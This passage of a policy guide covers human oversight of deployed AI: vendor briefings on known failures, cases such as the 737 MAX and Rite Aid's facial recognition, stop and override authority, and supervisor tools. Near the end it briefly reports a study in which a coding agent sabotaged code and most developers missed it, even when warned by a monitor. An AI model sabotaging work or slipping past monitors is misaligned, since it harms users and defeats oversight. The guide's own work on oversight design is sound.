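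All three tasks had a fixed set of possible answers, while an AI tutor's output is open-ended, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to language models. Cabrera and colleagues expect descriptions of open-ended systems to differ, for example by naming typical mistakes instead of giving percentages. The models' own explanations can't replace these descriptions. In the experiment on tutors' praise by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4's written reasoning made people more likely to accept a bad verdict. Unlike a behavior description, which is based on someone's tests of many answers, an explanation covers one answer and comes from the system being checked.

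### Misses and false alarms

A vendor can also tell supervisors whether a system is more likely to raise false alarms or to miss things. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 young adults at a Canadian university to find naval mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. An automated detector drew a box around anything it classed as a mine. It had two settings, each right 83% of the time. One raised false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines, while the other raised false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. The researchers told half the participants which setting was on and what false-alarm rate to expect.

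People who knew the detector's setting trusted it more, and they were about equally ready to report a mine in both settings. The others reported more mines when the detector raised more alarms, although mines were no more common. But knowing the setting did not make people significantly better at telling mines from rocks. Across both groups, people were right 81% of the time with the detector in its first setting, 82% with it in its second, and 84% in a later round without it.

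The likely reason is that a false-alarm rate doesn't show people which alarms are false. It can still change how they treat an alarm. If the supermarket's cameras tend to raise false alarms, the manager should look into an alert before accusing anyone. If they tend to miss thefts, he should not take an afternoon without alerts as proof that nobody stole anything.

### Why a single accuracy figure helps so little

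Vendors often summarize an AI's performance in one number, which hides the differences a supervisor needs to know about. Participants in Cabrera's study were told the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right 95% of the time on most items and only 20% of the time on some, such as woodpeckers. Participants who weren't given descriptions of the AI's behavior knew that it made mistakes, but they still followed it on the woodpeckers.

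The accuracy figure can also mislead when the thing a system looks for is rare. Suppose 1,000 people visit the supermarket and 10 of them steal. The cameras judge 90% of the thieves and 90% of the honest shoppers correctly, so the vendor can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. But they flag 9 thieves and 99 honest shoppers, so only one alert in twelve is for a thief. The manager would learn more from that figure than from the 90%. Knocton and colleagues suggest that researchers test whether telling people what share of alerts are real would help them rely on a detector appropriately.

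General warnings have a similar weakness. "AI can make mistakes, so check its output" applies to every message the tutor sends, so it doesn't help the teacher decide which to check first. She can't check them all, so she will probably check whichever she happens to see.

More information doesn't necessarily help either. Cabrera and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw more detail about a model became worse at noticing its errors, and they warn that people start to ignore messages that appear constantly. In a sixty-page manual, the line about negative fractions may sit between the browser requirements and the privacy notice. The vendor has little reason to cut anything, because leaving out a risk could get it sued. A specialist at the school or its local authority should still read the long manual, but the teacher should get the page.

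### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which lowered the plane's nose when a sensor showed it was too high. Boeing did not tell pilots about MCAS until after the first of two crashes. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and it pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few pushes before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, a similar failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight killed 157 people.

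The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing had expected pilots to respond. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize an unwanted movement of the stabilizer, act on it immediately and follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. It checked this in a simulator by making the stabilizer move as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor. The pilots in the simulator therefore never experienced the fault's other effects, including a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews of the two flights had to deal with these effects and the stabilizer movement at once. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the crews did not react as Boeing and the US aviation regulator had assumed.

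Koenig and Krisher reported in *Safety board* for the Associated Press that Boeing maintained pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew on the same aircraft noticed the stabilizer moving by itself, switched off its motor and flew on by hand. So the procedure could work for pilots who had never heard of MCAS, but only one of the three crews that faced the failure landed safely.

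Information alone did not prevent the second crash either. Nine days after the first crash, the regulator ordered a change to the flight manual that described the signs of the failure and told pilots to switch off the motor and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the nose was still trimmed downward and they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the motor was apparently back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. A written warning helps people recognize a failure, but they may also need to practice responding to it.

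The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure when they make assumptions about how pilots will respond. Similarly, if a vendor's safety plan depends on a teacher noticing that the AI tutor is teaching a wrong method and pausing it, the briefing should describe how that failure looks in a noisy room with thirty screens. The vendor should also watch some teachers try to spot the failure and pause the tutor.

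### Rite Aid's facial recognition

The manufacturer of the 737 MAX withheld information, whereas Rite Aid, according to the US government, never asked for such information about the system it deployed. The American drugstore chain used facial recognition in hundreds of shops from at least 2012 until 2020. Employees got an alert on their phones when the system matched a customer to a watchlist of suspected offenders. For most entries, employees were told to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

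Many matches were wrong. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in 2023 that the system once matched a single image more than 900 times in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. The training materials covered how to use the website and add people to the watchlist, but mentioned false matches briefly or not at all. Company policy called for one to two hours of training, but according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary of the complaint, Rite Aid almost never checked or recorded whether staff had received it.

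The first vendor had disclaimed all responsibility for its product's accuracy. According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not ask whether anyone had tested the product, and it did not ask the second vendor for test results either, although by then it knew about the false matches. The second system let employees report bad matches, and Rite Aid required them to, but the FTC alleged that the company did nothing to make sure they did.

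Shop staff could have caught some of these errors. Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition* describes an alert that matched a Black woman to a picture of what employees called "a white lady with blonde hair". The employees called the police and asked her to leave before they realized the mistake. In another incident, an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. A line such as "many matches are wrong, especially from blurry photos, so compare the faces before you approach anyone" would have met the test from the bird experiment, since anyone could have acted on it. It would have helped customers less if they looked like the person in the photo, and no employee in one shop could have noticed 900 alerts across the country.

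Rite Aid agreed to a settlement that barred it from using facial recognition for security for five years. Zboraj reported in *Rite Aid Banned From Using Facial Recognition as Part of FTC Settlement* that the company disputed the allegations, so they remain the government's account. Still, the FTC brought its case against the retailer, which is a warning to deployers that accept a vendor's silence.

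### What robotaxi companies give police and firefighters

Police officers and firefighters have to deal with a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine, even though they didn't buy it and don't work for the company that runs it. Robotaxi companies brief them better than many vendors brief their own customers. Waymo, the largest American operator, publishes a separate guide for each of its vehicle models and another version for California. It has also trained more than 35,000 emergency workers in person, at more than 150 agencies. In December 2025, it launched an online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association that is also open to ambulance crews and tow-truck operators (GHSA, 2025). The course covers how to approach the car, free passengers and disconnect the battery. It ends with an optional quiz, according to IoT M2M Council's *Waymo helps first responders deal with self-driving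 cars*.

California has required such guides since 2018 and made the rules much more detailed in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the change. The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. For driverless testing, the California DMV lists fifteen things that a company's plan for emergency workers must contain. They include:

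- where, at what speeds and in what weather the car is designed to drive;
- how to tell whether it is driving itself, how to turn that off, and how to confirm that it is off;
- how to cut the electrical power and move the car off the road;
- a phone number that reaches someone who can tell what the car is doing.

The company must also train local emergency workers, review the plan at least once a year and revise it in light of incidents. If a change to the cars or their operation materially affects how emergency workers deal with them, the company must submit a revised plan before it operates the cars with that change. An AI tutor's vendor could adopt the same rule for updates.

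A phone number helps only if someone answers. During a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Since July 1, 2026, companies have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

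The California list covers how to handle the car in detail, but no item specifically requires the company to describe how its cars tend to misbehave around emergencies. The last item covers only further risks that the company considers necessary to mention. A school should not copy this gap. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* reports that officials in Austin and San Francisco have complained that Waymo's behavior at emergencies is getting worse again. A guide can't fix that, but it could describe what a fire crew should expect. Waymo's training figures show how many people it taught, but not whether they handled the cars any better afterwards.

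### Why vendors stay silent

School staff need to be warned about known failures even if the vendor is already working on a fix, as it often is. New training data can be slow and expensive to collect, and Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews with developers who fixed one problem and found that the system then failed in unrelated ways.

Vendors have several reasons to withhold this page. Their lawyers, for example, may fear that a written list of failures will be used against them in court. But withholding it also carries legal risk, because American and European law can treat a missing warning as a product defect, although how this applies to AI is less settled. Supervisors have a better reason to worry, since a vendor could use the list to blame a teacher who missed a failure on it. The page should therefore list only failures that she can see and correct, and separately name those that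 the vendor is monitoring.

Some information helps people misuse a system. If pupils learn that the tutor reveals the answer after three wrong attempts, they will enter wrong answers on purpose. Spammers would benefit from knowing which spellings get past the moderator's filter. But most of a briefing is more like the fact that a tutor is bad at negative fractions, which is little help to anyone trying to misuse it. For the riskier information, the vendor can describe what the moderator will see and what to do about it, without explaining how to exploit the weakness, and restrict the page to staff. Some of it will leak, but spammers can also find weak spots by trial and error, so secrecy may leave the moderator knowing less than the spammers do.

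Trade secrets are a weaker excuse for withholding a behavior description. The description covers what a system does, which any customer could work out by using it for a term, and reveals nothing about training data or code. If the vendor worries that competitors will use the description in sales pitches, the school can agree to keep it confidential, as long as every teacher who supervises the tutor can read it.

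The vendor can check whether the page is still accurate with the same test questions it reruns to detect drift. This check responds to the most serious objection, that the product changes too often for any page to stay accurate. The vendor may even build on another company's model and have little control over when it changes. If every line on the page still holds after an update, the vendor doesn't need to send a notice. If the vendor can't find out whether an update changed how its tutor teaches, the school should know that before it signs the contract.

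### A sample briefing for an AI tutor

This one-page example briefing is for an imaginary product, and all its details are fictional. It leaves out the overall accuracy figure and the underlying model's name because neither would change what a teacher does in a lesson.

| AI tutor: briefing for class teachers | Version of November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| **What it is for** | Practice on mathematics topics that you have already taught, for ages 11 to 14. Do not use it to introduce a topic, set grades or support a pupil in distress. |
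| **Where it fails: negative fractions** | About one explanation in eight is wrong when a pupil subtracts a negative fraction. The steps look tidy, but the sign is wrong in the last line. Ask pupils to show you that line, and correct it on the board. |
| **Where it fails: pupils who have finished** | It often keeps asking questions after a pupil has the answer. You will see one-word replies and a bored pupil. Press "Next topic". |
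| **Where it fails: a different method** | It may teach a method for ratios that your class has not met. Pupils' written work will not match yours. Choose your method under "Class settings". |
| **What we have not tested** | Questions with diagrams, and pupils who are still learning English. Look at these chats more often. |
| **What we watch for** | Slow changes in quality, and right answers that pupils reach by a wrong method. Tell us if you notice either, but you do not have to look for them. |
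| **When it is unsure** | It gives no sign of doubt about mathematics. A wrong explanation reads like a right one. If it cannot read a photo of written work, it asks the pupil to type it. |
| **Pause pupil / Pause class** | Stops one chat, or all of them, within two seconds. Pupils keep their work and can still see the exercise. |
| **Correct** | Sends your message to that pupil. It does not change what the tutor tells anyone else. |
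| **Report** | Sends the chat to our staff, who reply within two school days. It changes nothing during the lesson. |
| **What changed in this version** | Explanations of negative whole numbers are now reliable, so you can stop checking them. Hints are longer, and slow readers may skip them. |
| **Whom to call** | For a fault during a lesson, call our helpline on 555-0100, from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on school days. A person answers within one minute. Pause the class if you can't wait. If you are worried about a child's safety, go to your child-protection lead first. |

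## The authority to stop or overrule the system

A teacher who has read the vendor's briefing knows what the "Pause class" button does, but she may not know whether the head teacher will back her if she presses it mid-lesson and the AI tutor turns out to have been right. Only the deployer can settle that, and it has to decide in advance which powers each supervisor has and what must happen after she uses them.

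### A ladder of powers

Four powers cover most situations, and each interrupts more of the service, or interrupts it for longer, than the one before.

| Power | Who should hold it | Cost of using it wrongly | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one output | Every supervisor | One person gets a wrong answer in place of a right one. | The system keeps both versions, and a colleague reviews a sample of them. |
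| Pause one session | Every supervisor | One pupil or customer waits, or carries on without help. | The supervisor looks at the session and either resumes it or escalates, usually within minutes. |
| Stop the system on site | The senior person on shift, or anyone who sees immediate danger | Everyone on site loses the system, including any protection it gave them. | Staff switch to the fallback. A named manager takes over the decision within the hour. |
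| Suspend it until reviewed | A named manager at the deployer, with a deputy | The site loses the service for days or weeks, and staff may return to a worse method. | The deployer and the vendor look for the cause. The manager decides on the restart and records why. |

Different people can have the authority to stop a system and to restart it. Stopping is usually urgent, and the supervisor is the one who can see the problem. Restarting can wait for someone who knows whether the vendor has fixed it.

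Stopping a system can also do harm. If a forum moderator turns off the filter, abuse that it would have hidden appears at once, so he might do better to hold new posts for approval. If a benefits office suspends its risk score, claims still need decisions, and some staff may go back to guessing who looks dishonest. The deployer should choose a fallback before it gives supervisors the power to stop the system. Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires deployers to suspend high-risk systems in some circumstances. The frontline supervisor won't make that decision alone, but her report may trigger it.

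The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, would give frontline staff more power than this table does. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a formal "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic problem, without risk of reprisal. That suits an office with one system and a few trained operators, but in a chain of 200 supermarkets it would let one floor manager switch off the cameras in every shop on suspicion alone. Letting the manager stop the cameras in their own shop and escalate concerns about the others gets most of the benefit.

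### Line-stop cords and stop-work authority

The phrase "stop the line" comes from manufacturing, and the best-known example of the practice is at Toyota's assembly plants. A worker who finds a fault she can't fix in time pulls a cord or presses a button. A board lights up to show where she is, and her team leader comes over. The line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point. If they have solved the problem by then, the leader cancels the call. Otherwise, that section of the line stops.

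Pulling the cord is therefore a call for help first and a stop second. Because most pulls cause little disruption, workers can use the cord for small doubts as well as obvious faults. A deployer can copy this by giving supervisors a quick way to call for help while the system keeps running, as long as a few more minutes of operation would do no serious harm.

Oil, gas and construction companies often give every worker, including contractors, the authority to stop a job that looks dangerous. US federal rules make this compulsory for offshore oil and gas. Anyone may stop work that poses an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental damage, and anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that the danger is over, and that decision must be documented in writing. Many administrative systems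 instead require a written record from the person who objects.

Having the authority to stop work doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had that authority on April 20, 2010, when a pressure test on the well gave inconsistent readings. The people running the test discussed them, accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. The well blew out that evening, and 11 workers died. A rule to stop whenever a reading is unexplained might have helped them more than another reminder that they were allowed to stop.

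The comparison with AI is limited because an assembly worker judges a part she handles all day, while a floor manager judges software whose inner workings he has never seen. The industrial precedents are useful for designing the procedure, but they don't show that supervisors of AI will stop the system at the right moments.

A car plant can treat frequent pulls as a sign that people are reporting problems early, whereas EDPS takes frequent intervention as a sign of a badly designed system and says nobody should put such a system into use until someone has dealt with the risks. These views are compatible if each stop leads to a repair. Twenty stops may mean that staff are alert if each is for a different small fault, but if they are all for the same fault, nobody is fixing it.

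### What happens after a stop

Suppose a forum's filter starts hiding every post that mentions a local charity, because the charity's name resembles a slur. The moderator finds a dozen of these posts in his queue and stops the filter. The next steps might go as follows:

1. He puts the fallback in place. Posts from new accounts wait for his approval, and the rest appear at once.
2. He sends the platform's duty manager two or three of the hidden posts and one sentence about what he saw. He doesn't have to explain why the filter did it.
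3. The duty manager takes over the decision. She can restart the filter, keep it off, or stop it on other forums that use the same version.
4. Someone searches for earlier harm. The stop protects only future posts, so staff have to find and restore the ones that the filter hid last week.
5. The platform and the vendor look for the cause, including why nobody noticed sooner.
6. The vendor changes the filter and tests it on the posts that it wrongly hid. The duty manager then restarts it and writes down why she considers it safe.
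7. She tells the moderator what they found, even if he was wrong. If he never hears back, he may not bother next time.

For the fifth step, EDPS recommends a root-cause analysis, which works back from the visible failure to the conditions that allowed it. In the same checklist, EDPS calls for a documented tie-breaker for cases where two overseers disagree, or where a person disagrees with a system that reports high confidence. Until someone breaks the tie, the system should stay in whichever state does less harm. On the forum, that probably means leaving the filter off. If the dispute is about whether a warehouse robot can detect people, it means keeping the robot still.

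### Why people do not use the power they have

A supervisor who wrongly overrules a system bears the blame alone, while one who wrongly follows it can blame the system. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) identifies fear of this blame as one reason why people with the formal power to override a system leave its output alone. Another is the feeling that they aren't expert enough to challenge it.

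Production pressure has a similar effect. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent out debt notices when the figures didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but investigations found that many processed them without a proper review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) attributes this partly to internal policies and targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Giving staff a stop button would have changed little while those incentives remained.

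People also defer to what they think the organization wants, even without an order. In the European Commission's experiments on hiring and lending, the professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether those interests were explicit or implicit. A floor manager who knows that head office is proud of its new cameras may leave them on without being told to.

A written promise not to punish stops made in good faith helps, but staff will judge it by what happens to the first person who stops the system needlessly. They'll also notice whether stops lose them money. If a shop loses part of its bonus whenever the cameras are off, its manager is penalized for every stop despite the promise. The deployer should remove such penalties from its targets before it announces the new authority.

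### Paperwork and the Polish profiling system

Small administrative burdens can also discourage people from using a power. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centers used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. It scored the answers to 24 questions, eight of which came from existing records, while a counselor entered the rest during an interview. About a third ended up in the third profile, which shut them out of most regular programs. The special programs meant for them were scarce, so most got no help. They had no right to appeal, but the counselor could change their profile.

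Counselors changed the computer's profile in only 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170, according to ministry figures cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Nearly half of the counselors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how.

Counselors could accept the profile without explanation, but to change it they had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska consider the written justification one of the reasons for the low figure. Counselors also had little time. In 2014, there were on average 234 unemployed people per counselor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds per question entered by hand.

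Counselors had reasons besides the paperwork not to override the system. According to EDPS, they lacked training and clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on these counselors into policy, organization, professionalism and technology. Nobody ran the same system without the justification box, so the paperwork's share of the effect is unknown. The figure also does not show how many profiles should have been changed.

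The 0.58% also understates how much judgment the counselors used. They decided how to phrase the questions and which answer to tick. For example, the 22 listed obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counselor ticked "too much competition" if she thought employers were put off by the lack of an address. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that many clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker, but others adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. A counselor who disagreed with the likely result could choose different answers, which required no paperwork. If some did this, the paperwork for overrides moved their discretion into the choice of answers, where the ministry couldn't review it.

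Similarly, workers using Allegheny County's child-welfare tool needed a supervisor's approval to decline a "mandatory" investigation but not to open one. Such an asymmetry may be deliberate where one mistake is much worse than the other, but often it is probably an accident of the form's design.

A deployer should keep the records, because it needs them to find faults in the system and to notice supervisors who overrule it for bad reasons. But agreeing with the system should take as much effort as disagreeing. The software can log both automatically and ask for a short reason in a random sample of cases, whichever way the supervisor decided. For a serious decision, such as refusing a benefit, the supervisor should give a reason every time. Weak reasons for a refusal, such as "the score was high", would then be easy to notice.

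### When overrides lose money

Some deployers have the opposite problem, with staff who overrule a good system too often. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, measured the cost of such overrides at a retailer that sells replacement car parts. A data-driven tool flagged parts for removal from particular stores, and the company's merchants could overrule it. For about 4,400 parts, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of the stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest.

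The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised profits for parts whose sales were still growing and lowered them for mature and declining parts. The tool had little sales history for new parts, and the merchants may have known something about demand that wasn't in the data yet. They probably had less to add for old parts, which had long sales records.

In a second experiment, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele gave merchants at a spare-parts chain a different power, to adjust the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm used to work out what to stock. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that this raised profitability by 4.92% compared with automation alone. The merchants cut the forecast's mean squared error by about 60% for growing products and hardly changed it for established ones. The fifth of products with the highest gross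 margins accounted for about 97% of the net gain. The adjustments reduced profits on some lower-margin products.

The two experiments involved different decisions, so they don't prove that correcting an input is better than overruling a result, but it is still sensible to let supervisors correct inputs. If a supermarket manager knows that a street festival will fill the shop on Saturday, he can enter that missing information in the scheduling software and let it recalculate forty people's shifts.

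Algorithms at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, set discounts that category managers can override. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested whether the company could block only the bad overrides. The first covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and blocked only the managers' prices that a formula predicted would do badly. Profits rose significantly. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries. Blocking all of the managers' changes reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profits. The changes that the formula predicted would do well did increase profits.

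The managers followed fashion closely and could react to trends that weren't in the algorithm's data, but they gave a product the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could vary it by country. As with the car parts, they seem to have helped when they had fresh information and hurt when they applied a simple rule to every case.

These findings justify some limits on routine overrides. A deployer could let supervisors change outputs freely for new products or unusual events, and ask for a second opinion when they overrule the system on a task it has long done well. The limits should not extend to stopping a system for safety. All three studies measured commercial results, and a bad discount costs the company some money, whereas a robot that fails to detect a person can kill them. Zalando's filter also used the company's predictions to decide which human decisions to block. If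 a safety system could block its supervisor's decisions this way, she couldn't stop it when its predictions were wrong.

### The objection that oversight protects the system

A more basic criticism is that giving frontline staff these powers may mostly benefit the system's vendors and buyers. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people are largely unable to provide the oversight that such policies require, so the policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate without fixing them and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest person takes the blame, and calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

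Real cases support both points. In 2020, the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS notes that an external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticized both Uber's arrangements and the driver's distraction. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

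Verfassungsblog (2025) raises the same doubt about EU rules that require online platforms to involve qualified staff after an automated moderation decision. It is unclear whether a person's presence brings accountability or is mostly symbolic.

The EDPS accepts much of this criticism but still considers oversight worthwhile as one safeguard among several. Its 2025 paper lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight, which are useful for testing the criticism because a deployer can correct only some of them.

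| Mistaken assumption | What a deployer can do about it |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was designed for. | Ask the vendor for automatic limits, and tell staff which conditions should make them stop it. |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person. | Require the vendor to build the handover, and test it. |
| Automation does not influence human judgment. | Where time allows, have staff decide before they see the output. |
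| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it. | Treat it as automated if staff rely heavily on the output. |
| Supervisors have the authority to decide. | Put the authority in writing and protect people who use it. |
| People and machines work better together. | Compare the pair with each working alone. |
| Supervisors have adequate means to override. | Try out the controls with the staff who will use them. |
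| Explanations improve oversight. | Check whether they help staff catch errors. |
| Oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings. | Fix the system or don't use it. |
| Supervisors know what to do. | Give them clear rules and practice. |
| Supervisors are able to do it. | Limit the workload, and leave enough time to take over. |
| Supervisors have fitting intentions. | Remove targets that reward them for looking away. |

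Deployers can adopt most of the remedies, so the objection doesn't show that oversight must fail. The Allegheny workers caught many wrong scores when they had the records, the time and the authority. But the remedies cost money, and a deployer that bought a system to save on staff has a reason to skip them and keep the supervisor for show. Green's criticism is strongest against such deployers and on the ninth assumption, where more authority or training doesn't help. If a benefits score is wrong for a third of honest claimants, a diligent official will correct some of the errors, and doing so may help keep the score in use.

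Claimants would be worse off if the official lost the power to overrule the score while the agency kept using it. Green proposes that before the public reviews the plan, an agency must justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. That puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system. A school or shop can apply the same idea by refusing to buy a product whose safety depends on staff catching errors, unless a trial has shown that staff can catch them.

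EDPS recommends responding to a failure by investigating the tools, alerts and procedures, and not making the supervisor a scapegoat. A safety driver who watches television has still neglected her job, but the company also gave her a job in which almost nothing happens and did too little to check that she was paying attention. A fair policy would hold supervisors to account for ignoring a problem they saw and had the power to stop, but not for missing one that nobody in their position could have seen.

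### A sample delegation for a floor manager

This example is for a fictional supermarket. The store director signs it, and every shift leader who stands in for the floor manager gets the same powers.

| Delegation of authority: floor manager | Camera alerts and scheduling software |
|---|---|
| **Correct one output** | You may dismiss any alert and change any shift before the schedule goes out. If the software lacks a fact, such as a street festival, enter it and run the schedule again before you change shifts by hand. |
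| **Pause one part** | You may pause alerts from one camera for the rest of your shift. Send the store director a one-line message saying which camera and what you saw. |
| **Stop a system in this store** | You may stop the theft alerts, the spill alerts or the scheduling software at any time without asking. Stop the theft alerts if they point to the wrong person twice in one shift, or once if staff have already approached the customer. |
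| **If someone is in danger** | Any employee may stop the system concerned and tell you afterwards. |
| **While a system is off** | Spill alerts: have someone walk every aisle each half hour. Theft alerts: rely on staff and the door guard. Schedule: reuse last week's and ask for volunteers to fill the gaps. |
| **Suspend until reviewed** | The store director decides, after you call. If you get no answer within an hour, the system stays off. The director tells head office if other stores may have the same fault. |
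| **Restart** | Only the store director may restart a system that you have stopped. The director writes down why it is safe and tells you what the vendor found. |
| **What you may not do** | Do not search, detain or accuse anyone because of an alert alone. Do not restart a system to meet a sales or staffing target. |
| **Records** | The software logs the alerts you accept as well as those you dismiss. Each week it asks you for a short reason on ten of them, chosen at random. |
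| **Our promise to you** | We will not discipline you, cut your bonus or mark down your store for a stop made in good faith, even if the system was working properly. |

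## Alerts, controls and workload

The sample delegation lets a floor manager stop the theft alerts without asking anyone. He can't use that power if the software has no switch for the alerts, or if he is too busy at the tills to notice that they have gone wrong. Supervisors need tools that show them a problem and let them act on it. They also need few enough sessions and alerts to have time to use those tools.

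### The minimum set of tools

Frontline supervisors can do most of their work with seven tools. The table describes these tools for a teacher supervising an AI tutor, but moderators, managers and officials need their own versions of all seven.

| Tool | What the teacher needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable view | One screen with each pupil's topic, progress and time since the last correct step, and the full chat one click away | She opens chats at random, or only those of pupils who complain. |
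| Alerts | A message when something happens that she can act on, with the sentence that triggered it | Quiet failures continue until she happens to look. |
| Correct and pause buttons | Controls that affect one pupil and work within seconds | She has to choose between tolerating a mistake and shutting down the whole class, so she usually tolerates it. |
| Stop | One control that ends every session and leaves pupils able to carry on working | She hesitates because she doesn't know what stopping will break. |
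| Takeover | The exercise, the pupil's steps so far and what the tutor told them | She starts the explanation again from the beginning. |
| Escalation route | A named person, a deputy, and a time by which one of them will answer | Her report sits in a mailbox, and after a while she stops sending them. |
| Record | What the tutor wrote, which alerts appeared, what she did and when | Nobody can find the other pupils who got the same wrong explanation, or show later that she acted. |

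A readable view seems to help people keep up with a system more than it helps them correct it. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents planning and monitoring tools, including a dashboard, for software developers who run several AI coding sessions at once. In initial interviews, 14 such developers described missing the moment when a session stalled or needed an answer. Then 16 developers did short coding tasks with and without the tools. With the tools, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and ran about one more session at their busiest. But they did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting the AI when they stepped in. A summary can show that a session is stuck, but finding out why usually means looking at the work itself, so the teacher needs the full chat close at hand.

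Alerts don't guarantee a response. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to notice sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

### Stopping in a safe state

The stop control should leave the system in a safe state, where it does no harm by being stopped, and cutting the power often doesn't achieve this. A robot arm that loses power may drop what it is holding, so its brakes have to hold the load. A robotaxi that stops where it is may block a fire engine. If scheduling software stops halfway through a shift swap, two employees may each believe that the other is working on Saturday, so the software has to finish or undo the swap before it stops.

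In a safe state, the AI tutor's chat might freeze, with a message that the teacher has paused it, while the exercise and the pupil's work stay on the screen. The response to self-harm should keep running. If a pupil wrote about self-harm just before the pause, the alert must still reach the child-protection lead, and the pupil should still see whom to talk to.

Many safe states are safe only for a while. A forum can hold new posts for approval for an hour without much harm, but after two days most conversations will have stopped. The deployer should set a time limit for each safe state and decide what happens when it runs out. It should also ask the vendor to demonstrate the stop control while the system is in the middle of a task, because a control that works on an idle system may fail on a busy one.

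### England's standards for AI in schools

In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) describes several of these tools in its product safety standards, which it updated on January 19, 2026. The standards are guidance, mainly for companies that supply AI products to schools and colleges, though schools can use them to judge a product. For products that pupils use, the department expects vendors to:

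- log what pupils write and what the AI answers;
- alert local supervisors when a pupil looks for or reaches harmful content, or writes something that suggests a risk to a child's welfare;
- collect the contact details of the school's safeguarding lead during set-up, confirm them before activation, and send that person high-risk alerts "within an agreed timescale";
- report on attempts to reach prohibited content in a form that non-expert staff can understand and that doesn't add too much to supervisors' work.

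Vendors must also have a formal complaints procedure that covers how a school can escalate a safety problem and get it resolved quickly.

Asking for the safeguarding lead's details before activation is a simple way to prevent alerts from going to an unread mailbox, since the product can't go live until someone has been named to receive them. But the section on monitoring leaves some difficult choices to the school and the vendor. It gives no figure for the timescale and no limit on false alerts, and its list of expected features does not include a pause or stop button for the teacher. Pupils may write to a tutor at ten in the evening, so the contract should name who receives an alert at that hour and state how soon they will respond. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites examples for an online resource, developed with the department, that will show what the standards mean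 in practice.

The department also wants teachers to get data on how long each pupil uses a product and how often pupils get it to do their thinking for them. A teacher can read that once a week, so it doesn't need an alert.

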